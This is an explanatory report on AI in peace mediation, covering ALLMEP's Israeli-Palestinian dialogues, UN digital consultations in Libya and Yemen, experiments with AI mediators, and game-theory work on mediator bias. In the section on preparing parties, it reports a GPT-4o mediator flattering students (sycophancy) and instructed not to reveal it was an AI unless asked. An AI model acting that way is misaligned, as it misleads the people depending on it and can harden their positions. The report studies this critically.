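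For the rankings in the final joint vote, the organisers used two further equal-power measures, which give each group the same weight whatever its size. A Dowdall score gives a statement 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, and the organisers averaged these points within each group and then across the three groups. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first places, which the organisers measured by averaging the three groups' shares of first places. These averages prevent a large group from winning by numbers alone, but unlike with max-min agreement, two groups that agree can still outweigh the third.

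### What the peacebuilders agreed on

In the separate dialogues, participants named red lines for their own side's conduct and for what they would accept from the other side. For each of the top three things that Israeli Jews would not accept from Palestinians, the Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza had set themselves a related limit, and the same was true in reverse. For instance, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said their own side should not talk of deporting Palestinians.

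Some of the pairs match only loosely. One Palestinian red line was supporting the war on Gaza and regarding the Israeli army as moral, and the closest Israeli one was harming Palestinian civilians. An Israeli could oppose harming civilians and still support the army. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the paired statements are not equivalent. The Palestinians also answered after the Israeli dialogue, so their answers may partly have been a response to it. Even so, the lists gave each side some evidence that the other recognised its fears, and the organisers say the lists helped restore trust before the joint dialogue.

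One red line on the Israeli list, justifying the attack of 7 October, nearly caused a serious problem. When the facilitators reviewed it, some feared that it would forbid any discussion of why the attack had happened. After talking it through, they agreed that participants could analyse the causes of the attack but that claiming it was morally right would remain a red line. This distinction between explaining and justifying proved useful in later discussions of other painful subjects. It is probably the clearest example of mediation in the project, and it came from a conversation among people, not from the bridging software or the LLM.

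About 120 people took part in the joint dialogue. They produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region:

| Joint statement | Audience | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% |
| An international fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | World leaders | 93% |
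| A place for civil society in peacebuilding discussions | World leaders | 94% |
| A global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | World leaders | 93% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | Residents | 92% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
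| Form a regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% |

Each demand to world leaders therefore had at least 90 per cent agreement within each group, and each message to residents had at least 84 per cent. The demand for a ceasefire and hostage release ranked first, with a Dowdall score of 0.88 out of 1, which means that, on average across the groups, at least 76 per cent of members put it first. No other demand scored above 0.33.

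Support was lowest, at 84 per cent, for the message on occupation and settlements, one of the most politically specific. That fits the concern that people agree more easily on general statements, although the figure is still high for a sentence that many Israeli politicians would reject outright. Konya and colleagues avoided the word "occupation" in their own descriptions of the conflict to stay neutral, but large majorities in all three groups were willing to use it.

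The LLM's instructions for the joint dialogue called for statements that were concise but not vague, but none of the ten specifies where a border would run, who would govern Jerusalem or what would happen to refugees. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) examines more concrete terms, using survey data from Israelis and Palestinians on agreements with eight clauses. Each clause has two options, such as freezing settlements or continuing them, or making Jerusalem a joint capital or dividing it. This gives 256 possible agreements, and searching them could find trades that voting on one sentence at a time would miss. The experiments are preliminary, and survey respondents do not have to live with the agreement they choose.

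Agreement was also high partly because the organisers selected answers for broad support before the final vote. According to ALLMEP's October 2024 summary, Israeli Jews put more emphasis on building relationships and addressing trauma, while Palestinians stressed justice, self-determination and an end to occupation. When participants had to choose a strategy, 53 per cent preferred putting pressure on leaders and 42 per cent preferred building public support. ALLMEP considers the two kinds of work compatible, but one side may see the other's priority as a delaying tactic. For example, a Palestinian negotiator may see years of dialogue about trauma as a substitute for changing who controls the land.

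### People who were willing to talk

Konya and colleagues present the project as a case study and say it was not research. They had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether human drafters would have reached the same agreement, or whether the separate dialogues made the joint one possible. They released the joint statements meant for outsiders and the earlier findings that had helped the joint dialogue, but withheld voting figures for individual groups because someone might have used them to inflame the conflict. That is a sound reason in wartime, but the selective release leaves outsiders unable to judge how much the groups disagreed about everything else.

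The most important limit is that all the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to join, and people who refuse to speak to the other side were absent. If 5 per cent of a population would join such a dialogue, and 90 per cent of them endorsed a statement but only 30 per cent of everyone else did, support in the whole population would be 33 per cent. The 90 per cent figure would be accurate for the people in the dialogue but almost useless for predicting a referendum.

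Participants may also have shared professional interests. Two of their five demands, for an international fund and for a place in peacebuilding discussions, could directly benefit organisations like theirs. ALLMEP had campaigned for such a fund for years before the dialogues, and describes it as its core demand in *The People's Peace Summit* (2026). Britain agreed to host a conference in London on 12 March 2026 to help set up the fund, then put the conference on hold after the war with Iran. The dialogues added a joint Israeli and Palestinian endorsement to an existing campaign.

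Agreement among willing people can still be useful. It gives outsiders a text that neither side can dismiss as the other's propaganda, and it may help people on both sides keep working together during a war. The 2024 dialogues were the first phase of an ALLMEP research programme called AI Pulse. In June 2025 ALLMEP held a larger digital dialogue and poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders, according to the programme's *AI Pulse* page. The exercise preceded a conference in Paris. ALLMEP's *It's Time 2026* (2026) quotes a French diplomat who called the content of the Paris declaration the backbone of the New York Declaration, a plan for a two-state solution that 142 countries supported at the UN. If the diplomat is right, the peacebuilders had some influence on foreign governments, though much less on Israel's, which voted against the New York Declaration.

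### What the wider public would accept

AI Pulse moved on to surveying the general public in 2025, starting in Israel. Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) describes plans for a parallel process with Palestinians, using what would be the first online panel in Palestine. According to ALLMEP's *AI Pulse US Poll Report* (2025), about 73 per cent of Israelis in each of three surveys that year were at least open to a regional deal that normalised relations with Arab states and recognised a Palestinian state. In the April 2026 poll, 74 per cent of Israelis were at least open to such a deal, and 81 per cent of Palestinians could accept one.

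Other polls are much bleaker. Vigers (2026) reports in *Most Israelis, Palestinians Do Not Want Two-State Solution* that Gallup found little support for a two-state solution on either side. According to Israelinfo's *Опрос Gallup*, 26 per cent of Israelis and 32 per cent of Palestinians were in favour, while 65 and 58 per cent were against. Gallup did not survey Gaza. Tel Aviv University found in July 2026 that 29 per cent of Jewish Israelis supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority. In a September 2026 poll, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Poll finds fewer Israelis, Palestinians believe peace is possible*, only 17 per cent of Israelis and 21 per cent of Palestinians thought peaceful coexistence was possible.

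The questions differ enough to explain much of the gap. ALLMEP asked Americans whether the regional deal was essential, desirable, acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and counted every answer but the last as supporting or accepting it. That came to 91 per cent of respondents, made up of 51 per cent who wanted the deal and 40 per cent who were merely willing to put up with it. If the Israeli surveys used the same scale, their 74 per cent would include people who find a Palestinian state barely tolerable and would vote against it if they had a better option.

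The deal also offers Israelis something in return. Mitvim Institute's *The Israeli Foreign Policy Index 2025* (2025) found that 55 per cent of Israelis supported a package that combined a demilitarised Palestinian state with the return of hostages, an end to Hamas's rule and military power in Gaza, and normal relations with the Arab world. *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a joint survey by the Palestinian pollster PSR and Tel Aviv University, found that adding incentives raised support for a two-state package to a majority on both sides. Without them, more Israeli Jews preferred a single unequal state under Israeli rule than preferred two states.

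These results are more encouraging for a mediator than Gallup's alone, because mediators offer packages, and people who reject a Palestinian state in the abstract may accept one as part of a larger trade. But a survey question can simply include normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the end of Hamas's rule, whereas a mediator would have to secure them. The AI Pulse surveys also asked about a regional deal, not the ten joint statements, so they don't test whether the public would endorse what the peacebuilders wrote. ALLMEP campaigns for such a deal, which is another reason to read its figures alongside those of pollsters who don't.

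### Digital dialogues in Libya and Yemen

The UN has used Remesh closer to official negotiations. Konya and colleagues count more than 60 UN dialogues on the platform since 2020, in countries including Libya, Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti. The envoy's team decides what to do with participants' answers after the software sorts them.

On 17 January 2021 Stephanie Williams, then the acting UN envoy for Libya, held a digital dialogue with 1,000 Libyans. A committee of the Libyan Political Dialogue Forum, a body the UN had brought together to choose an interim government, had just finished four days of meetings in Geneva. *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), from the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL), reports that more than 70 per cent of participants considered the outcome positive. The full Forum approved the committee's proposal within days. The dialogue came too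 late to shape the proposal, but it may have helped Williams show the Forum's members that the public wanted them to accept it. Nothing published appears to show that the dialogue changed anyone's vote.

EnterpriseAM, an Egyptian news outlet, goes further and reports that Libyans' answers reached the negotiating table during the ceasefire talks, where they were taken to represent public opinion. Even if negotiators read them, the answers came only from people who had internet access and chose to take part. The warring sides also had strong reasons to sign the October 2020 ceasefire, since their forces had been deadlocked around Sirte for months, with Turkey backing one side and Russia the other.

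Williams has described the online dialogues partly as a way to counter disinformation and abuse. In an interview for ICIP's *Peace in the digital age*, she discusses them alongside the mission's work with social media companies, at a time when online attacks were endangering women who took part in the talks. The dialogues could serve that purpose well without changing the text of any agreement.

In Yemen, the UN envoy's office consulted more than 500 people in 2020, a third of them women, according to *AI & PEACEMAKING*. The dialogue took place live and in Yemeni Arabic, which few earlier consultations could have done at that scale. It quickly showed the envoy the views of people who rarely have access to the talks. But the government and the Houthi movement did not agree on a nationwide truce until April 2022, and there seems to be no public evidence that the consultation influenced its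 terms.

Libya's later history shows why a peace process should not be judged by how many people it consults. The elections planned for December 2021 never took place, and in June 2026 Global Issues' *Libya's political process regains momentum, but window for action is narrowing* (2026) still described a stalemate between rival authorities in the east and west. By then the UN had held another round of talks, the Structured Dialogue, with about 120 Libyans. According to UNSMIL, the dialogue's virtual sessions and online surveys reached 10,451 people, but New Kerala (2026) reports that its recommendations were only advisory. The rival authorities could learn what the public wanted and still decline to hold an election that might remove them from power.

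## Guiding a dispute: AI mediators compared with people

Mediators between rival leaders usually begin before the first joint meeting by preparing each party and working out which interests lie behind its demands. During meetings, they calm anger, choose when to speak, and propose trades between issues. Researchers have tested AI systems on all of these tasks, though mostly in small disputes with volunteers.

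Such tests are older than LLMs. In the early 2000s, the negotiation researcher Daniel Druckman and colleagues tested a program that questioned negotiators when their talks stalled, estimated how flexible they were, and offered stock advice such as dividing a large issue into smaller ones. Volunteers played delegates of two invented countries in a dispute that resembled the crisis before the 2003 Iraq war. Those who used the program reached more agreements than those who only took time to reflect. Pairs who used it together at one screen also reached more agreements than pairs with a human mediator, but negotiators found the human more helpful.

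In a later experiment in Denmark, pairs received the same kind of advice from a screen, a person, or a humanlike robot whose operator sat in the next room. Pairs with the robot reached more agreements than pairs with the person, so how advice is delivered may matter as well as its content. But in both experiments the human mediators had to follow a script, which removed most of their advantage over software.

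### Preparing a party for talks

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI system with professional mediators at preparing people for a negotiation. Each of 38 students imagined a disagreement with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes with the AI system, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other 18 spent the same time with a human mediator. One part of the system talked to the student, while others predicted the student's preferences, checked each message before it went out, and wrote a report for the human mediator who would run the talks.

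Students' trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. The AI inferred what the students cared about with 36 per cent less error than the human mediators, a useful skill for finding the interests behind a demand.

However, the AI agreed with people too readily. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the humans. On average, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (up 0.20 points) and less important after talking to a human (down 0.36 points). The AI's behaviour looks like sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A mediator that flatters each side in private could make both less willing to compromise.

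Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. With 22 new students, its rate of affirmation fell to 16.8 per cent. Trust rose from 3.00 to 3.41, but with so few students the rise could easily be due to chance. People may trust a mediator less when it pushes back, even if that helps them.

Neither study followed the preparation with a negotiation, so we don't know how it would affect an agreement. The system also had instructions not to mention that it was an AI unless someone asked. That may be harmless with students, but a delegation that discovered halfway through peace talks that the system was an AI would have good reason to walk out.

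### Trading one issue for another

Once a mediator knows what each side cares about most, it can look for a trade. For example, a government and an armed movement might disagree about who controls a border crossing and how many prisoners go free. Each side divides 100 points between the two issues by importance. The government puts 70 on the crossing and 30 on the prisoners, and the movement does the reverse.

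| Outcome | Government | Movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues down the middle | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The government keeps the crossing and frees all the prisoners | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| The movement takes the crossing and the prisoners stay in jail | 30 | 30 | 60 |

If each side gives way completely on the issue it values less, both do better than if they meet halfway on both issues. The gain comes entirely from the difference in priorities. If both sides put 70 points on the crossing, every division gives them a combined 100 points, so one side can gain only what the other loses.

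Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, measure the room for such trades with a formula for integrative potential:

integrative potential = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two sides' lists of points, treated as vectors. The formula multiplies the lists issue by issue, adds up the results, divides by the product of the vectors' lengths, and subtracts that from 1. The result is 0 when the two sides have identical priorities and 1 when each side cares about only one issue and those issues differ. The example above gives 1 − 4,200/5,800, or about 0.28.

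The experiment simulated a dispute over a basketball jersey. A buyer has ordered it online for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The two sides could bargain over the refund, the reviews and apologies. GPT-4o always played the buyer, and 164 people in the United States played the seller. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, human novices recruited online mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. The AI mediator used two models from August 2025, GPT-5 mini to judge whether to step in and GPT-5 to write the messages.

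The AI suggested a trade in 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. In one dispute it proposed either a return for a full refund, with the buyer paying postage, or a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. One human mediator told the parties that both would "have to make some compromises".

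Where the two sides' priorities differed most, disputes with the AI mediator tended to produce more total points than those with a human, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.056) and is suggestive at best. The talks broke down in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were novices who may not have helped at all, so they are a weak standard of comparison for the AI.

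Both kinds of mediator could also see how each side had divided its points. In political talks, mediators spend much of their effort finding this out, because parties hide their priorities. If the movement in the example pretends to value the crossing at 70, hoping to get more in return for giving it up, the mediator will see no trade to propose. Bergen and Kraus's system had to infer preferences, but it spoke to only one side and so could not look for a trade. Neither experiment required a system to both infer preferences and look for a trade.

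Another weakness is that an LLM plays the angry buyer, and it may respond to another LLM's suggestions more readily than a person would. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that their results may not carry over to disputes between two people. Points are also a poor model of issues on which people refuse to bargain. For example, a movement might trade a border crossing for prisoners but regard any offer for a holy site as an insult.

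### Calming people down

The clearest result of the jersey experiment was that the seller's messages expressed less anger, fear and sadness just after the AI mediator spoke than just before. GPT-4.1 rated these emotions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the combined score fell from 0.24 to 0.18. The human mediators produced no significant change.

Mediators tend to step in when tempers are highest, and tempers often cool by themselves. To allow for this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have stepped in during the disputes without a mediator. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, which makes it more likely that the AI's messages caused the fall in the mediated disputes. The measurement of emotion is less convincing, because GPT-4.1's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human readers for anger (0.58) and hardly at all for fear.

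Reducing anger does not always help. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express their emotions freely. When a mother describes her son's disappearance to the people she holds responsible, they can learn something from her anger that a calm summary would leave out. A mediator that treated every sharp sentence as a problem would probably lose her trust, and possibly that of her whole delegation.

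A mediator can also calm people without bringing them to agreement. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to write mediating messages for hostile arguments on Reddit, and another LLM to simulate how the users would reply. The simulated users became less abusive but hardly less argumentative. In the jersey experiment, real sellers also calmed down without becoming significantly more likely to settle.

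### Choosing when to speak

A mediator who steps in too early may stop the parties from solving a problem themselves, but the parties may disengage if the mediator waits too long. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could choose the right moment. GPT-4o mini wrote 158 ten-turn conversations between fictional people from different countries, each with a clash of values introduced between the third and eighth turns. Six models then had to name the turn at which a mediator should step in.

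Random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. Two models did worse, and the best, Llama-3.3-70B, was right 35.8 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues summarise the results as below 33 per cent, slightly lower than their detailed figures. Five of the six models usually chose a turn that was too early, and their choices depended more on the turn's position in the conversation than on what the speakers had said. Asking the models to reason step by step made most of them less accurate.

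All six models dated from 2024 or early 2025, and several were small by the standards of the time. Much stronger models existed when the study appeared in September 2026, so its results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The fault also seems correctable, since three of the smaller models scored between 92 and 98 per cent after training on 1,503 similar conversations. Real talks will be harder because they don't have a single correct moment planted in advance.

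The AI in the jersey experiment rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10 after every message, and spoke when its rating was above 7. It spoke an average of 7.1 times per dispute, compared with 6.2 for the human mediators. Both kinds of mediator intervened often, given that either side could end the dispute after eight messages.

### Advice on Mexico, Sudan and Syria

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that advises on negotiations and political transitions, has tested LLMs on much more dangerous problems. In *AI on the Frontline*, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) asked six models for advice in three situations drawn from IFIT's work. A Jesuit priest in Michoacán, Mexico, wanted to open talks with a drug cartel. A teacher in Darfur, Sudan, belonged to a civilian resistance committee that opposed both armies in the war. A Kurdish moderate was taking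 part in a dialogue in Aleppo, Syria. Helping the priest is AI-assisted mediation, while the other two cases are closer to advising one party, and the AI itself did not mediate in any of them.

IFIT's reviewers judged each reply on ten criteria without knowing which model had written it. A "strong yes" scored 10, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" minus 5. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, equivalent to a "yes" on every criterion. The average score in 2025 was 26.7.

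| What the reply should do | Average score out of 10 in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Respect local leadership and knowledge | 5.7 |
| Suggest supporting measures, such as legal incentives or wider backing | 5.2 |
| Encourage the user to consider other people's perspectives | 4.3 |
| Concentrate on achievable results over ideology | 3.3 |
| Consider whether something other than negotiation might work better | 2.7 |
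| Warn of the risks in its own advice | 2.2 |
| Plan the steps in sequence | 1.9 |
| Acknowledge trade-offs | 1.3 |
| Check the facts of the conflict before advising | 0.2 |
| Check who the user is and what the user wants before advising | 0.1 |

The most common fault was giving advice without asking anything first. Replies averaged 638 words, and almost none began by asking about the facts or the user's goals. The lack of warnings is probably more dangerous, because a priest who approaches a cartel in the wrong way may be killed. ChatGPT scored below zero on risk.

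Bussemaker and Freeman tested the free versions available on 26 June 2025, because local peacemakers were most likely to have those. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Mistral's Le Chat. Stronger paid models already existed, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A year later the average score had risen to 37.1, but none of the six passed, according to IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026). ChatGPT came first with 47.0 and Claude second with 42.0, while Gemini fell from 37.8 to 30.6. The announcement names the products but not the versions, so it is unclear whether the best models of August 2026 would have done better.

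Instructions raised scores more than a year of new models did. In 2025 IFIT added a paragraph before the scenarios telling the models to ask clarifying questions, disclose risks and acknowledge trade-offs. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT rose from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek from 20.7 to 50.3, but the other four models still failed. The score for warning of risks rose from 2.2 to 5.8, and the score for checking facts from 0.2 to 4.7.

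These gains are somewhat overstated. IFIT took the instructions from its own marking scheme, so the models were told what they would be marked on. The retest also used only the Mexico and Syria scenarios, according to IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025), but the comparison was with the earlier average for all three. The gain over the earlier scores for those two scenarios alone is nearer 16 points. That is still large, and suggests that the models had more knowledge of good practice than they used without instructions. Anyone building an AI mediator would write such instructions, so the scores without them probably understate what a purpose-built system could do.

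### Roommates and armed groups

AI looks promising as a mediator in the experiments but poor as an adviser in IFIT's tests, partly because the studies used different standards of comparison. Hale and Gratch compared the AI with novices, whereas IFIT scored it against a list of good practices and did not give human experts the same test. An experienced mediator might well answer the priest's message with only a few good questions, and that reply could fail IFIT's test even if it earned full marks on two or three of the ten points.

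Scoring only the first reply is therefore unfair to any adviser who would ask questions before giving advice. It also misses faults that develop over a long exchange. In the first roommate study, the part of the system that checked messages rejected only 2.6 per cent of them, because each compliment looked harmless by itself and the flattery became a problem only as it accumulated. Longer tests on real conflicts are possible. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) used 90 multi-turn scenarios to look for failings such as false balance.

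Scores also depend on the grader. Li and colleagues had an LLM grade the messages written for Reddit arguments, and the models averaged about 8 out of 10. When IFIT tried LLM graders, they were consistently too generous, so it relied on people instead. The two studies graded different tasks, but high marks from an LLM are weak evidence that a human party would find a mediator any good.

The disputes differ most. The roommates had three issues to settle, and the seller risked losing a three-dollar bonus. In Michoacán, the priest needs to know who commands the local gunmen, which police officers they pay, and whether a promise from one commander binds the next. Little of this is written down where a model could learn it. An experienced mediator would spend months finding people who know, and would judge from their faces and silences how much to believe. An AI system can ask the priest what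 he knows, but it has few other sources.

For now, the strongest case for using AI is to prepare parties and suggest trades while a human mediator checks its work. Hale and Gratch mention an earlier study in which human mediators got better results the more closely their conduct matched what an LLM would have suggested. That is only a correlation, but it gives inexperienced mediators a reason to consult an LLM. Letting AI mediate alone would require stronger evidence, and Hale and Gratch call for comparisons with trained mediators before anyone uses such systems where the stakes are high. A useful trial would have human parties on both sides, run over several sessions, and require the mediator to discover each party's priorities.

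## Whether a mediator must be impartial to be believed

A mediator eventually has to warn one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. A true warning can prevent a war if the side receiving it believes it. But that side will also ask what the mediator gains by giving it. Scholars have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a mediator should want anything except peace.

In *The Intermediaries* (1967), Oran Young gave the traditional answer that a third party is useful only if the parties see it as impartial, meaning that it has nothing to gain from helping either of them. Many diplomats agree. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to prevent the Falklands War in 1982, wrote that an honest broker "must, above all, be neutral".

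Young's definition combines two things that can vary separately: how a mediator treats the parties (impartiality) and which terms the mediator would prefer (mediator bias). Haig admitted that his sympathy was with the British but still tried to act impartially.

Zartman and Touval reject the traditional view that a mediator must be impartial, arguing that parties accept a mediator who can produce an outcome they want, neutral or not. Pakistan let the Soviet Union mediate after its 1965 war with India, although Moscow had supported India, partly because a friend of India might be able to bring it to an agreement. In Rhodesia, African leaders suspected Britain and the United States of sympathy with the white settlers, but that made the two countries more promising as mediators because they might be able to deliver the settlers' consent. Even so, a mediator can't take up one side's cause and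 ignore the other's interests. These cases show that partial mediators sometimes succeed, but not how often they fail, because Zartman and Touval drew mainly on successful mediations.

Without the leverage to bring an ally to an agreement, an AI system could offer only information and ideas, and scholars have usually thought that mediators with so little power are better off neutral. Kydd, in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), argued that a biased mediator is better suited to conveying one important kind of information.

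### Haig in Buenos Aires, Chernomyrdin in Belgrade

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, Haig sent an envoy to Argentina's president, General Leopoldo Galtieri. The envoy told him in Spanish that Britain would fight if the talks failed, and that the United States would support it. The warning was true, but it did not persuade Galtieri, who replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

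In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin visited the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević. According to a Russian source, the Russians told him to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's latest proposals.

Kydd attributes the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig wanted Argentina to withdraw, so he had reason to say Britain would fight, whether or not he believed it. Russia was on Serbia's side and would not have urged Milošević to give way unless it thought he had to.

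The two cases illustrate the argument but don't prove it. Britain had already sent a naval task force, and if that didn't convince Galtieri, a more trusted messenger might not have either. Milošević had been through more than two months of bombing, which may have persuaded him regardless of who the messenger was. Kydd also notes a rival account by Andrew Stigler, in which Russia's preferences no longer matched Serbia's and the threat of invasion was unimportant.

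His more surprising claim is that neither side will believe a mediator who favours nobody and wants only peace when the mediator warns that the other side is ready to fight. Such a warning makes peace more likely, since a frightened party concedes more, so the mediator has a reason to give it whether or not it is true. Both sides know this and disbelieve even a true warning.

### An illustration with numbers

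This example greatly simplifies Kydd's argument and uses invented numbers. A must decide whether to concede to B. If A concedes, B always accepts and A gets 60. If A holds out, it gets 100 when B yields and 20 when B fights. The mediator has a private signal about B's resolve, which is equally likely to be "high" or "low".

| What A knows | Chance that B fights if A holds out | A's average payoff from holding out | A's payoff from conceding |
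|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is high | 70% | 44 | 60 |
| The signal is low | 10% | 92 | 60 |
| Nothing about the signal | 40% | 68 | 60 |

If the mediator reports honestly and A believes the reports, A concedes after "high" and holds out after "low". War then occurs only when the signal is low and B fights anyway, which happens in 5 per cent of cases (half of 10 per cent).

Suppose the mediator cares only about peace and has received the low signal. If it tells the truth, A will hold out, with a 10 per cent risk of war, whereas if it lies, A will concede, with no risk. The mediator therefore says "high" whatever the signal, and A, who can work this out, ignores it. Left with the 40 per cent estimate, A holds out every time, and war comes in 40 per cent of cases. By trying to avoid war on each occasion, the mediator has made it eight times as common as it would be with an honest mediator.

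A mediator who favours B does no better, since it also wants A to concede whatever the signal. Suppose instead that the mediator shares A's payoff and loses a further c if there is a war. After a low signal, it gets 92 − 0.1c on average by telling the truth and 60 by lying, so it reports truthfully if c is at most 320. After a high signal, it gets 60 by telling the truth and 44 − 0.7c by lying, so it never wants to hide the danger. This mediator can care a great deal about avoiding war and still be believed, because it also dislikes seeing A concede unnecessarily.

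B has reason to accept this friend of A's as a mediator, because A concedes half the time with a mediator it believes and never concedes without one. But if A would have conceded without any advice, an honest report could only hurt B, and B might refuse the mediation.

In Kydd's full model, A can offer any division of the disputed good, and B's cost of fighting can take any value within a range. The mediator's payoff is:

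b · x if there is a deal, and b · p − m if there is a war

Here x is the share that A keeps, p is A's chance of winning a war, m is the mediator's own cost of war, and b measures the mediator's bias. A mediator with a b of 0 cares only about peace, and one with a b of 1 cares about A's share as much as A does. In one of Kydd's numerical examples, A holds 60 per cent of the good, has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and hears from a mediator whose signal is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If war costs A and the mediator 0.3 each, the mediator reports truthfully only if b is between about 0.78 and 1.38. A mediator with a lower b exaggerates B's resolve, while one with a higher b is, in Kydd's phrase, "more royalist than the king" and plays down the danger so that A will concede less.

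Kydd concedes that this mediator looks rather like an adviser, but replies that real mediators often give such advice. Advising is still only one of their tasks, and on a single issue a mediator can do it for only one side, because it can't prefer both sides' terms at once. The argument shows how a friend of one party can persuade that party to concede, but not that biased mediators are better at drafting or calming people down.

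### Vouching for an opponent

Each side may also need to know whether the other will keep its word. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, applied the same reasoning and found that bias is harmful. A mediator that favours a government might be glad to see the rebels disarm and then lose, so the rebels have no reason to believe its assurances. A mediator that wants only peace again lacks credibility, because it would tell the rebel movement in the earlier example that the government was more likely than the necessary 57 per cent to keep its word, whatever it really thought.

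If the parties deal with a mediator only once, both can believe it only if it prefers no agreement to one that lets either side exploit the other. According to Kydd, a mediator has this preference if it wants a moderate settlement for its own sake and does not fear war too much. When George Mitchell began mediating in Northern Ireland, he told the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Kydd remarks that, taken literally, this would have made him unbelievable when he vouched for either side. Mitchell's talks led to the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, so the parties either did not take him literally or had other reasons to trust him.

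One such reason is reputation. In a second version of Kydd's model, parties keep hiring a mediator until it vouches for someone who then cheats. The prospect of future work can then keep a mediator honest even if it is somewhat biased or cares only about peace. Kydd thinks this could work for UN mediators or for Scandinavian countries that specialise in mediation. He is more doubtful about Bill Clinton at Camp David in 2000, because success would have brought enormous rewards and Clinton was unlikely to mediate on that scale again.

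Local mediators may risk the most by lying. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, points out that religious and civic leaders go on living among the parties after the talks, so lying is risky for them. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues make a similar argument about democracies, whose press is more likely to expose a mediator's deception.

Reputation is better at deterring false assurances than false warnings. If a mediator vouches for a government that then attacks, everyone finds out that the assurance was wrong. But if the mediator in the illustration falsely reports "high", A concedes and nobody learns whether B would have fought. A might notice after dozens of disputes that the mediator had never reported "low", but few people mediate that many.

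### What counts as impartial

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, started from a model much like Kydd's but concluded that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define impartiality. Rauchhaus calls a mediator impartial if its favourite settlement lies between the deal that a resolute opponent would accept and the deal that only a weaker opponent would accept. This mediator prefers compromise, whereas Kydd's unbiased mediator has no preference about terms.

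| Model | Mediator who cares only about peace | Mediator who favours one side's terms | Mediator who prefers a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kydd on resolve | Not believed | Believed by the side it favours, within limits | Not considered |
| Rauchhaus on resolve | Not believed | Can be effective | Most effective |
| Kydd on keeping promises | Not believed, unless it has a reputation to protect | Believed only by the side it favours, unless it has a reputation to protect | Can be believed by both sides |

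In all the models, a mediator who would say anything for peace is useless as a source of information. This result is stronger than any claim about bias because it holds whichever definition of bias one uses. It is also the most important result for AI, because a developer might easily assume that an AI mediator should want only peace.

### What the records of past mediations can show

Rauchhaus tested the theory on SHERFACS, a dataset that divides disputes into successive phases, including those before and after fighting breaks out. Mediation that supplied information was highly effective, more so than other kinds of intervention, including coercion. Impartial mediators did better than biased ones. The phases help to establish whether mediation came before or after a change in the fighting, but the dataset has no direct measure of what the mediator privately wanted or whether anyone believed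 its reports. Its five-point rating of bias is based on evidence such as aid to one side, public statements and past relations.

An earlier study by Christopher Gelpi supports Kydd on a different point. If only a friendly mediator can persuade a party to concede, the party closer to the mediator should give up more. Gelpi examined crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that the state challenging the status quo did worse when it was allied to the mediator. But Kydd admits that many of these mediators were great powers, which may have bribed or threatened their allies instead of informing them.

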